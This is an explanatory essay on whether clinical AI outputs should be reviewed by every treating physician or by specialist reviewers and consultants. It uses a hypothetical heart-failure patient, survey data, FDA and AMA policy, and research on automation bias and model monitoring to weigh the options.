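# Who Should Review Clinical AI Outputs: Specialist Reviewers or Every Physician

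## What needs review, and the ways to divide the work

Clinical AI systems are programs that take in data about a patient, such as vital signs, an X-ray image or a recorded conversation, and produce an output a clinician can act on. The output might be a risk score, a finding marked on the image, a draft note, or a suggested diagnosis or treatment. Some outputs are wrong, so a hospital that uses them has to decide who checks them and how closely.

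In the United States, AI outputs are mostly reviewed by the clinician treating the patient. An issue brief from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI, acting as the "final filter" for a suspected lung cancer, a sepsis warning or a drafted message. The brief also expresses doubt that people review such material consistently.

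### How many physicians use AI, and for what

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 US physicians, who answered in January and early February. Of these, 72% named at least one current professional use of AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey summary's figure of over 80% is too high because it also counts the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offers. All of these figures are self-reported, and a little of the rise may come from the 2026 questionnaire listing 17 possible uses instead of the earlier 15.

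| Physicians who use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patient messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this is work with text. But the 17% for assistive diagnosis may understate how often AI is involved in clinical decisions, because a physician can also type a question about a patient into a search tool and count it as research. OpenEvidence is the most popular such tool in the US, and Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports on its logs. Its monthly users, who include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, rose from 355 in January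 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis alone for 13.9%. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* adds that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data, and that about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics. A surgeon who asks about a kidney drug is probably less able to spot a bad answer than a kidney specialist.

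Training has not kept up with use. In the American Medical Association survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training, and only 11% of those with some training had received "a lot". Of the physicians surveyed, 55% want their practice to consult them when choosing AI tools, and another 30% want responsibility for putting AI in place. When asked which regulation would most raise their trust, 31% ranked clear liability rules first, more than chose any other measure.

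### One patient, four outputs

Suppose Joan Pratt, who is 71 and has heart failure, arrives at an emergency department short of breath. Ten days ago she ran out of her diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid from the body, and she tells the physician this.

Software records the conversation and drafts the note, and the draft lists the diuretic among her current drugs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used such software for 7,545 notes. It sorts the errors into accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (content the software made up) and bias. Some errors are easy to notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language clinic where the software transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and where one cardiology draft advised a patient to continue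 chemotherapy.

Joan's note reads like a correct one, and only someone who remembers the conversation, plays the recording or asks her again will find the mistake. The mistake may do no harm for weeks, or it may harm her the same evening if someone prescribes from the note.

In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey whose respondents included 141 British general practitioners already using the software, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, and about half considered the errors minor or insignificant. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found hallucinations and omissions infrequent, but relied on clinicians auditing their own notes. Counts like these include only the errors clinicians noticed, so they would omit an error like Joan's if her physician signed the note without noticing the error.

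Next, the software reads her chest X-ray and marks a patch at the base of the right lung as possible pneumonia, but it is fluid from her failing heart. The software can also make the opposite error and miss something that is there. How quickly either error does harm depends on the finding. A missed collapsed lung can kill within hours, while a missed small tumour may take a year or more to matter. To notice either error, a reviewer has to look at the image itself, preferably next to earlier ones, and a radiologist can do that from another building.

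The physician then asks a diagnostic assistant for its best explanation. From the note and the X-ray finding, the assistant suggests pneumonia and a course of antibiotics. The suggestion is sensible given those inputs, but it is wrong. Joan has too much fluid because she stopped her diuretic, and antibiotics won't remove it, so she will probably get worse over the next day or two. To see this, a reviewer needs the history, the examination, the blood tests, and some idea of what else could explain them. Checking the suggestion against the note would only confirm it, since the note contains the original mistake. AHRQ also warns of "functional fixedness", which here means that clinicians are less likely to think of other diagnoses once a plausible one is on the screen.

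On her second night, Joan is on a ward where a deterioration score runs in the background, estimating each patient's risk of soon needing intensive care or dying. One widely used version comes from Epic, whose record system has about 41% of the US inpatient market. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies of Epic's predictive models. At one alert threshold, the deterioration index caught 50% of cases, and 6% of its alerts were correct. At a higher threshold, 14% of alerts were correct, but the index caught only 24% of cases.

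So a nurse or physician who answers a hundred alerts at the lower threshold will find about 94 patients who were not going to deteriorate. Missing a patient who is deteriorating is a worse error. Suppose Joan's breathing gets harder overnight while her score stays under the threshold. She may have only hours, and anyone who looked at her or her latest vital signs would see the trouble, but her case never reaches a reviewer because there was no alert. Reviewing alerts can therefore filter out false alarms but can't catch the patients the score misses.

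### Checking an output and checking a system

*Output review* means that a person checks one AI output before it affects care or soon after. Joan's physician does this when checking her draft note against memory. *System review* means checking how an AI system performs over many patients, both before the hospital buys it and during use. A hospital team does this when it compares last year's alerts with the patients' outcomes.

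Neither can replace the other. For example, 6 in every 100 alerts might be correct until the laboratory changes how it reports a test the model depends on, after which only 3 in 100 are. A physician who sees ten alerts will probably see no correct ones in either case, with a chance of about 54% at the old rate and 74% at the new one, so even careful review of each alert can't reveal the change. Over 10,000 alerts, the number of correct ones falls from about 600 to about 300, while chance alone would move these counts by only a few dozen.

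Epic's sepsis model shows how a vendor's measurements can differ from the performance a hospital gets. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but Patel and colleagues found a value of 0.65 across the outside studies. Among nine hospitals in one network, the values ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. At the worst of those hospitals, the scores were barely better than chance, and physicians were unlikely to discover this from their own patients. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first, with no clinician acting on its scores, and to budget for monitoring afterwards. Epic now offers newer versions that a hospital can fit to its own data, but the review found only one published outside test of them.

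System review can also show that a hospital needs a different or simpler tool. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores across 362,926 patient encounters. The machine-learning model eCARTv5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.895. The National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, came second at 0.831, ahead of Epic's index.

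None of this would have helped Joan with her note. A documentation system can have an excellent record over thousands of visits and still list a drug that she no longer takes. In the 2024 pilot, physicians formally rated 356 of the 7,545 notes. That is enough to estimate how the software performs, but catching errors in the other 7,189 notes still depended on whoever signed them.

The two kinds of review inform each other. AHRQ advises hospitals to ask vendors for validation data and known failure modes, define what counts as an AI-related safety event, give frontline staff a way to report one, and compare performance in use with the vendor's figures. Those reports come from the people who review outputs, so a physician who corrects a draft without reporting the error protects that patient but gives the hospital no information about the software.

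### Three ways to divide the work

*Review by the treating physician* means that the physician responsible for the patient checks every output about that patient. Joan's physician would check the note, the X-ray finding, the suggested diagnosis and any alert while also seeing other patients and doing other work. This physician has examined Joan and heard about the diuretic, but may know very little about how any of the four systems tends to fail.

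In *review by specialists*, clinicians judge AI outputs or AI systems, as an assigned part of their job, for patients whom others treat. "Specialist" here covers two rather different jobs.

One way to divide the work is to have reviewers work through a queue. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes a queue that Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, set up for deterioration alerts in Northern California. Kaiser removed the deterioration scores from frontline clinicians' screens. Nurses at a remote site monitor the alerts around the clock, do an initial chart review, and call the rapid response nurse at the patient's hospital. The two nurses discuss the case, and the hospital nurse then consults the physician on the ward. At the time of the paper, the programme handled about 16,000 alerts a year for 21 hospitals, or roughly two per hospital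 per day. The bedside physician still decides what to do, but hears only about the alerts that the nurses pass on.

The other job is advising colleagues on request, which is part of what proponents of an "algorithmic consultant" have in mind. An adviser can miss errors that a reviewer with a queue could catch, because the reviewer sees every output in the queue and the adviser sees only those that a colleague already doubts. Joan's physician saw a tidy note and a matching X-ray finding, so would have had no reason to ask for advice.

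*Tiered review* gives riskier outputs more human review and checks some outputs only by sampling. A hospital might require a physician to confirm every suggested diagnosis, send deterioration alerts to remote nurses, and have someone read one in twenty translated leaflets. Someone has to sort the outputs into tiers beforehand, and their risk can be hard to judge. In Joan's case, a draft note misled the diagnostic assistant, though draft notes seem to belong in the lighter tier.

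### Measuring a reviewer

Comparing these arrangements requires counting two kinds of result. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong. If a reviewer checks 200 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and recognises 14 of the wrong ones, the catch rate is 70%.

A *wrong override* is a change to, or rejection of, a correct output. Suppose the same reviewer also alters 9 of the 180 correct outputs. Even if all 14 recognised errors are fixed correctly, 15 outputs are now wrong, because the reviewer missed 6 errors and introduced 9. Without review, 20 would have been wrong. The review still helped, but much less than the 70% catch rate suggests, and a study that reports only the catch rate does not show this difference.

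*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny. A low catch rate alone doesn't prove it, because some errors are hard to see, so experimenters need to compare readings made with and without the suggestion. If physicians misread 5 of 50 X-rays unaided, and an equally skilled group misread 20 of the same 50 when each was shown with a wrong AI finding, the 15 extra misreadings would measure the effect of the wrong findings.

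AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, where people monitor a system poorly because it is so seldom wrong. A physician who has signed two hundred accurate drafts in a row is poorly prepared to catch an error in the next one. Time pressure and heavy workloads make automation bias worse, according to the same brief, and these are the conditions that lead hospitals to buy the tools. Reading every draft closely takes up some of the time that the software was supposed to save.

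## The case for review by every treating physician

US clinicians already review most AI outputs about their own patients, and there is a serious argument for continuing to do so. The treating physician knows the patient, can examine and question them, has to make the decision anyway, and can stay skilled at judging only through practice. Each premise is at least partly true, but they don't all support the same amount of review.

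### Why the treating physician

Clinical AI works from what someone recorded, and records leave a lot out. *Why care resists coding*, which is mainly about AI that communicates with patients, argues that such systems learn statistical patterns from data that has lost part of its context. *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the power to reject a recommendation isn't enough, because the clinician also has to judge whether it fits the patient's circumstances. In Joan Pratt's case, the missing context was one sentence about running out of her diuretic. A physician who had treated her for years might also remember that she ran out last winter and that her X-ray looked much the same then.

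How well the treating physician knows the patient depends on the setting. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II rightly hedges when he describes the clinician in the room as someone "who presumably knows the patient." The emergency physician met Joan only that evening, and the physician covering her ward on the second night may know her only from a handover. Physicians are most likely to know their patients in a family practice and least likely to on hospital night shifts, when a deterioration score matters most.

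Someone other than the physician may also know the fact that matters. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64 Reddit threads, most of them about sending patients home from hospital. Contributors described information about whether a patient is ready to leave as spread across records, staff, bedside observation and family. These are unverified accounts from people who chose to post, but they fit Joan's case, where the patient herself was the only reliable source on her drugs.

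A better argument is that treating physicians can examine and question the patient, even one they have just met. Any physician in the room can ask Joan what she took this morning and check her ankles for swelling. This gives the reviewer evidence that the AI never had and that isn't in Joan's faulty note.

A reviewer can catch some errors without seeing the patient. At the June 2026 meeting of the American Medical Association (AMA), a delegate described an AI program that reported an HbA1c of 11.2 and diagnosed diabetes. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over about three months, and 11.2% would mean badly controlled diabetes. The number was the patient's haemoglobin, a different blood measurement. The story is third-hand, since the delegate heard it from a colleague and it appears in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a blog's copy of a news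 report. If it happened as told, it is a good argument for having a clinician check the output, but a clinician who wasn't treating the patient could have caught the error by opening the laboratory report.

The treating physician has to decide whether to give Joan antibiotics no matter who checks the suggestion. Using a separate reviewer adds a conversation in which details can get lost. The treating physician is also most likely to see the note, the X-ray finding and the suggested diagnosis together, and so to notice that the diagnosis depends on a mistake in the note.

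The last premise is about skill. Pilots who leave routine flying to the autopilot get less practice, yet they have to take over when it fails. A physician who sends every doubtful output to a colleague could lose practice in the same way. But signing off an AI's answer isn't much practice either, because a physician who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray has mostly practised agreeing. So the premise supports having physicians reach their own judgement before they see the AI's, which takes longer than checking a finished answer.

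### What the AMA adopted in June 2026

The AMA's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, considered several of these points in June. The AMA's press release describes AI as an assistive tool that should not make decisions on its own, and quotes AMA chief executive John Whyte on patients' need for "a physician who understands their individual needs".

*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that delegates directed the AMA to seek legislation and regulation for AI that works autonomously or semi-autonomously in diagnosis, prescribing or care management. Such tools would have to "be used at the direction of the treating physician" and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. The AMA will also promote enough transparency in decision support for physicians to judge a recommendation. This may include showing its sources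 and grading the strength of the evidence. The delegates "highly recommended" training before AI is used in the medical record, covering the harms a generated document could cause.

None of this obliges a physician to check every output. The AMA can only lobby for laws, and a physician can direct a tool without checking everything it does. For example, a physician could direct software to renew routine prescriptions and then look at one renewal in twenty. The policies clearly support the treating physician's control but are much less specific about how much that physician has to read.

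The American Academy of Family Physicians came closer to a rule about checking. Awesome Capital reports that its speaker, LaTasha Seliby Perkins, wanted more study before any resolution but said the academy "supports using AI where physicians can verify the output". A strict reading of that statement would also limit which tools a practice should use, because a physician can verify a draft note far more easily than a risk score.

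Another delegate, Leanna Knight, warned that health systems might use AI disproportionately in underserved communities, so that vulnerable patients get an algorithm while others get a physician. Requiring every patient's own physician to review the output would guard against this, provided those communities have physicians with time to do it. Price is worried about the same patients but doubts that their physicians have the time. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that rushed, poorly funded settings have the least room for careful oversight, and that AI able to work safely without constant clinician review could widen access to care.

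### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relies on clinicians who can check the basis of a recommendation. The agency issued its current final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on January 29, 2026, to replace a version about three weeks old.

The guidance explains which decision support software counts as a medical device and so falls under the FDA's oversight. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software for health professionals escapes that oversight only if it meets all of these criteria:

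1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

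The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, what data they used, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also show the clinician any gaps in the patient's data, such as missing or corrupted values.

The law therefore leaves some software unregulated partly because a clinician can check its recommendations. This supports review at the bedside. However, the software only has to make review possible, so meeting the criterion doesn't show that anyone does it. In one of its examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure, the FDA assumes that the user has "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the list.

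The FDA drops that assumption for urgent decisions. Software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis of the recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

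In Joan's case, the X-ray software is a device because it analyses an image. A diagnostic assistant that works from symptoms and test results might escape regulation in an outpatient clinic, but probably not if its maker intended it for emergencies. Her deterioration score resembles one of the FDA's examples of a regulated device, software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can escalate care immediately. Physicians still review the outputs of regulated devices, but the FDA doesn't rely on their review alone to ensure safety.

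### The thyroid nodule

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an essay in the BMJ, presents the main argument against this position. It describes an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormone disorders, who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer, and the endocrinologist can accept the flag or override it.

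| | The nodule is benign | The nodule is cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's finding | The patient has unnecessary and possibly harmful care | The biopsy can find the cancer |
| Override it | The patient avoids a biopsy, and the physician has to document the decision, justify it and reassure the patient | The patient's diagnosis comes late, and the physician may be liable for the delay |

Accepting a false alarm can do the patient considerable harm. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted ACR TI-RADS Assessment of Thyroid Nodules* explains that most thyroid nodules are benign, and that too many false alarms can lead to repeated scans, needle biopsies, inconclusive results and avoidable surgery. The physician bears little of this harm, but overriding the alarm takes the physician's time immediately and carries a legal risk that may last for years.

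Suppose the endocrinologist sees 100 flagged nodules that all look like benign cysts, and 98 of them are. Overriding every flag spares 98 patients an unnecessary biopsy but delays two cancer diagnoses. Whether that is better for patients than accepting every flag depends on how much harm the biopsies and the delays do. The physician has a clearer reason to accept the flags, because overriding them requires 100 justifications and risks two lawsuits, and accepting them mostly avoids both.

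This endocrinologist has the patient in the room, did the examination, and disagrees with the AI, which is everything the defenders ask for. A study of catch rates would count this case as a success because the physician recognised that the output was probably wrong, even though the patient could still have a needle put into their neck.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the usual arrangement rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients while reliably detecting and correcting errors from complex AI systems. They add that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend clinician review before anyone acts on an output, and that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Regulators have not checked some of the tools, including many risk scores in emergency departments and general-purpose chatbots in primary care.

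An older worry is that physicians won't pay enough attention when they review AI outputs. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argued that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable protection against AI errors, and suggested ways to design systems that support it. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, go further and argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to a cursory approval. Both papers are commentaries, and trials that measure how many errors reviewers catch are better evidence of how often review fails. The thyroid case doesn't depend on those measurements, because the physician in it was paying attention.

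### An ordinary clinic visit

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen turned these complaints into a test with four conditions for effective oversight, set out in a 2026 commentary that Duke Health summarises in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. The reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) gives the original term for the time condition, "cognitive space", which suggests that reviewers need free attention as well as time. Atiku and colleagues describe the conditions as interlocking, so a reviewer who lacks one may benefit little from the others.

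Suppose Joan recovers, goes home, and sees her regular physician two weeks later in a 20-minute appointment. AI has already summarised her hospital stay and estimated her risk of readmission. During the visit it drafts the note and suggests a change of dose, and afterwards it drafts a message to her.

The physician knows Joan well but knows little about the software. The summary repeats the hospital's claim that she was taking her diuretic when she fell ill, and the physician can correct that by asking her. The readmission score is harder to judge, because the physician would need to know whom the developers tested it on and how well it works for people like Joan. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a paper on cancer care, says that giving clinicians final authority is not enough unless they also have this kind of information, including how uncertain the model is.

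Price describes a defect that a physician could hardly see in one patient. Software detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment. The Regulatory Review also reports his point that clinicians often fail to identify flawed models even with tools meant to expose the flaws.

The visit most clearly lacks time for review. To find something missing from the summary, the physician has to read the record it summarises. If that takes five minutes, and each of the other four outputs takes a minute and a half, review uses 11 of the visit's 20 minutes. The software saves some typing time, but the clinic may already have filled it with another appointment. Contributors to two of the threads that Atiku and colleagues studied expected this. Their expectation is weak evidence of what clinics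 do, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a clinic can't use the same minutes to see more patients and to check outputs.

The physician can rewrite the note and ignore the suggested dose. Atiku and colleagues call this output-level authority, and contrast it with system-level authority over recurring defects, workflow rules and whether the software stays in use. Joan's physician probably has very little system-level authority. If the summaries keep listing drugs that patients have stopped, the physician can correct each one, only to get another the next morning. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a required signature documents a checkpoint but doesn't show that the signer could have changed anything.

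The physician can intervene more easily on some outputs than on others. The physician can correct the draft note before signing it. But correcting the clinic's note may leave the hospital's copy unchanged, and the next tool that reads that copy will repeat the error. If nobody phones Joan the following week because her readmission score is wrongly low, the physician may never have a reason to think of intervening.

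So the visit meets the conditions reasonably well for the note and the message, and poorly for the score.

### Better design and protected time

Defenders can reply that all this describes bad working conditions, which hospitals can change. Angus, Khera and colleagues say in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, its users' training and the setting. If so, poor review in a rushed clinic doesn't show that physicians would review badly everywhere. *Beyond Automation* lists what an organisation would have to supply, including time, training, authority, access to information and a route for escalating problems.

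Some critics want similar changes. The Regulatory Review reports that, for the short term, Price advises giving clinicians clear and limited roles in oversight, with training and continuing support. Atiku and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure the checking work that remains before they count any time as saved. A hospital that keeps the present arrangement should make these sensible changes whatever it thinks of the wider argument. They would fix much of the problem with Joan's clinic visit, because a 30-minute appointment and links from each line of the summary to its source would let her physician check the documents properly.

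Training and good labelling can teach a physician how developers tested a score, but only system review can show how it performs at this clinic. Price also expects automation bias to persist after medical schools teach students about AI.

Protected time helps with planned appointments but does little in an emergency. Physicians can't set aside a quiet half hour in advance for the night when Joan's breathing gets worse, and the FDA acknowledges this problem by excluding time-critical software.

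Better design can give every physician authority over individual outputs. Authority over the system is harder to share, because a hospital with 500 physicians can't let each of them set the alert threshold. It can name a person who has to answer their reports, which gives physicians a say in the decision but not control over it. Better design also doesn't remove the thyroid problem. A hospital can shorten the form for overriding an AI finding, but the physician's legal exposure depends on courts and medical boards.

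Physicians also still can't intervene in every case. Software can hold a draft or a suggested order until the physician confirms it, but that doesn't help when a score stays too low to raise an alert, as Joan's did on the ward.

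## The case for specialist reviewers

Joan Pratt's regular physician could correct a draft note but had no good way to judge her readmission score. Proponents of specialist review want hospitals to employ someone who can judge such scores. They argue that judging a model requires knowing how its developers built and tested it, that few physicians know this, and that hospitals can't realistically teach it to all of them.

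Most of these proponents want a specialist who advises colleagues on particular AI outputs and looks after the hospital's AI systems, not one who checks every output. The treating physician would still see Joan's outputs first and decide what to do about them.

Marwaha, Yuan, Poddar and colleagues (2025) make a detailed proposal of this kind in *The algorithmic consultant*. They start from studies in which physicians who saw a model's output did not reliably make better predictions, even where the model alone outperformed them. Labels that list facts about a model, and heatmaps that colour the part of an image it relied on, rarely fixed this. These studies are a good reason to look for help, but they don't show that a consultant would help. Showing that would take a trial comparing physicians with and without one.

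### A consultation about one patient

Suppose Joan has a CT scan after she recovers, and it shows a small nodule in her lung. Her physician wants to know how likely it is to be cancer, and the hospital has several models that estimate this. *Clinical artificial intelligence* (Mahajan and Bates, 2025) describes a similar choice, in which one model might perform best with genetic data, another with imaging, and another only in certain demographic groups.

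The physician calls the algorithmic consultant, who begins by choosing a model. Joan has had no genetic test, so the consultant rules out the model that needs one. For each of the others, the consultant compares the patients in the training data with Joan and with the hospital's own patients. A model trained mostly on heavy smokers in their fifties may be unreliable for a 71-year-old woman who never smoked. The consultant also reads the published evaluations and any test the hospital has run itself.

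The consultant then helps the physician interpret the result. Suppose the chosen model flags 90% of cancers and 20% of benign nodules, and it flags Joan's nodule. At the cancer centre where the developers tested it, 30% of nodules were cancer. Out of 1,000 nodules there, the model would flag 270 cancers and 140 benign nodules, so about 66% of its flags would be correct. If only 5% of nodules in patients like Joan are cancer, it would flag 45 cancers and 190 benign nodules per 1,000, so about 19% of its flags would be correct.

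A physician who had read only the developers' results might send Joan for a biopsy because of the 66%. Marwaha and colleagues expect the consultant to correct for such limitations and for the physician's own biases, such as sticking with the first number they heard. The physician and Joan then decide between a biopsy and another scan in a few months.

All this starts only when a physician has a question, and Joan's emergency physician had none. As a partial solution, Marwaha and colleagues suggest software that searches patient records for signs that someone is using a model badly and alerts the consultant, much as pharmacists receive alerts about problematic doses. Such an alert might catch a physician using an adult model on a child. It probably wouldn't have caught Joan's misdiagnosis, because her physician used the assistant on a suitable patient and its answer was sensible given the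 faulty note.

### Looking after the hospital's models

The consultant's other job resembles a pharmacist's management of the formulary, the list of drugs that a hospital has approved. Marwaha and colleagues describe work that covers a model's whole time at the hospital:

1. Vetting: the consultant tests a product on local data and can hold it back until it proves safe. They give the example of a transcription tool that made up clinical content.
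2. Restricting: the consultant decides which patients, situations and types of user a model is for.
3. Monitoring: the consultant tracks how well the model performs in use and whether it performs worse for some groups.
4. Retraining or retiring: the consultant decides when medical practice or the data have changed so much that the model needs new training or should go.

*The clinical artificial intelligence department* (Cosgriff, Stone and colleagues, 2020) sets out how a hospital should test a model. The hospital first tries the model on recent data that the developers didn't use to build it. Next, it runs the model on current patients without acting on the results. Staff then act on the results, and the hospital checks whether patients do better. After that, it regularly checks the model's calibration, meaning whether the predicted risks match what happens. If 30 of every 100 patients with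 a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate, the model needs refitting.

Cosgriff and colleagues conclude that a hospital can't simply buy a model and switch it on. The uneven results for Epic's sepsis model support this conclusion.

Monitoring also requires knowing which patients a model has affected. In *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022) point out that hospitals usually know who received a drug but often can't tell who has had a "dose of AI". They propose registries to record this exposure. Without a registry, a consultant checking whether AI summaries had led to prescribing errors would have trouble finding the patients to compare.

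A consultant could have faulty software changed or withdrawn, which a treating physician who corrects one summary at a time can't do. The hospital would have to give the consultant that authority. Marwaha and colleagues see the consultant as carrying out a strategy set by senior staff such as a chief health AI officer, so these superiors might still overrule the consultant if they like the software.

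### Stewardship, departments and a new kind of physician

The proposal has precursors. In *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) suggested that health systems set up programmes to oversee AI, as stewardship committees oversee antibiotic use. The programmes would ensure that the technology was safe, effective and fair to diverse groups of patients.

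Cosgriff and colleagues wanted a whole department of clinical AI that would test models, do research, train staff and share responsibility for the hospital's data. They complained that isolated groups of researchers had published many models, but that only a handful had been evaluated prospectively on patients, and that the results were often unimpressive.

Medical Xpress' *Physicians urge hospitals to become 'artificial intelligence ready'* (2020) quotes one of the physicians, David Stone, as admitting that clinicians might find such departments unnecessary "or, frankly, crazy". He argued that it was better to get the system right near the beginning than to fix it later. That chance has mostly gone, because physicians already rely on the tools that a new department would take over.

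Panch and colleagues build on both ideas by calling for a medical specialty with "ultimate accountability" for deploying clinical AI, and a separate body to oversee the specialty's work, as institutional review boards oversee research on people. The separate body is sensible because a department that chose or built a model has a reason to judge it favorably.

Under Panch and colleagues' plan, hospitals would regulate most clinical AI locally. National regulators would handle tools that work without clinician review, could do serious harm, or are designed for use across a country. Local regulation would therefore apply mainly to tools whose outputs a clinician still reviews, so the new specialists would add to the treating physician's review without replacing it. Panch and colleagues accepted in 2022 that the plan wasn't yet feasible, partly because the specialty didn't exist.

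Mahajan and Bates call their version a clinical AI physician, who would put outputs in context, explain their uncertainty and monitor updates. They accept that people without clinical training can design and validate models, but think physicians are better placed to see how an output relates to a patient's care and preferences. They leave open whether the role should be its own specialty or a track within an existing one.

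### Training the specialists

Marwaha and colleagues propose adding a track to existing fellowships in clinical informatics, the specialty that deals with health information systems. Fellows would study data science, reasoning with probabilities, the limits of methods that explain a model's output, and how to manage a model from purchase to retirement. They would also practise giving consultations.

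Mahajan and Bates say that informatics fellows already learn about health information technology, data exchange and decision support. They would add four skills: interpreting how a model performs in different populations, watching for declines in its performance, managing updates to models that change, and explaining risk to patients and staff. They don't say how long this training should take. They recommend teaching general principles of appraisal over mastery of any one product, since products change quickly.

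McCoy, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and training for the impact of large language models*, separate what every clinician should know from what a specialist should know. These are some of their distinctions:

| | Every clinician | AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | Knows whether it applies to the clinical situation | Judges whether the type of model suits the task |
| Failures | Recognises and limits them during care | Designs trials and monitoring |
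| Bias | Knows that a model may perform worse for some groups | Identifies the bias and finds more representative data |
| Generated text | Doubts it appropriately and verifies it where necessary | Tests how small changes in a prompt alter it |

The tasks in the column for every clinician are demanding. Physicians who can do all of them would rarely need a consultant for an ordinary output. Without that ability, they may not know when to call one.

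Some hospitals and professional societies already have parts of this in place. *The Critical Factors Affecting the Deployment and Scaling of Healthcare AI* describes an AI centre at Chi Mei Hospital in Taiwan, which has paid for hundreds of healthcare workers to take courses lasting four weeks to four months. Staff propose ideas, discuss them with analysts and engineers, and put the approved ones into practice. The emergency department joined first, and the centre then adapted its systems for surgery, anaesthesia and intensive care. This shows that one team can serve several departments, but this team mainly builds tools, so it is not an independent reviewer of them.

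*Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus recommended by four professional societies, includes a "Physician Collaborator" who helps developers choose a use for a model, prepare its data, and test and monitor it. The University of Michigan's DATA-MD programme, which Price mentions in an interview with Michigan Law, teaches clinicians how to use medical AI and what problems to look for. Neither trains clinicians for the bedside consultation that Marwaha and colleagues describe.

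### The comparison with radiology

Cosgriff and colleagues trace the first radiology department to an accident. In 1890, Goodspeed and Jennings made an X-ray image at the University of Pennsylvania without realising it. They understood what they had done only after Röntgen's discovery, and Goodspeed then began working informally with surgeons. That work led to a division and then a department, where clinicians, engineers and researchers developed the technology together. Cosgriff and colleagues think this kept clinicians in charge of a tool that outside developers might otherwise have controlled.

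The history supports putting people with different skills in one team. It gives weaker support for having specialists judge AI outputs, because a radiologist usually has the main evidence in the image. In Joan's case, the evidence against the pneumonia diagnosis included something she said in the emergency department, but an AI specialist in another building would have had only the faulty note.

Radiologists also read scans routinely, whether or not the treating physician has doubts, whereas an algorithmic consultant would mostly work on request. McCoy and colleagues more modestly compare the consultant to a radiologist who helps a colleague choose a scan or understand an unexpected result. That is much closer to what the consultant would do.

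Imaging also did not stay entirely with radiologists. The endocrinologist in the thyroid case did the ultrasound during the visit. AI could develop the same way, with specialists handling the difficult models while other physicians learn to judge the few they use every day.

### The comparison with pathology

Mahajan and Bates argue that, just as not every physician interprets biopsies, not every physician may be equipped to judge a complex model. Pathology shows the value of concentrating cases among specialists, because a pathologist who reads thousands of biopsies learns to recognise patterns that a surgeon might see once in a career.

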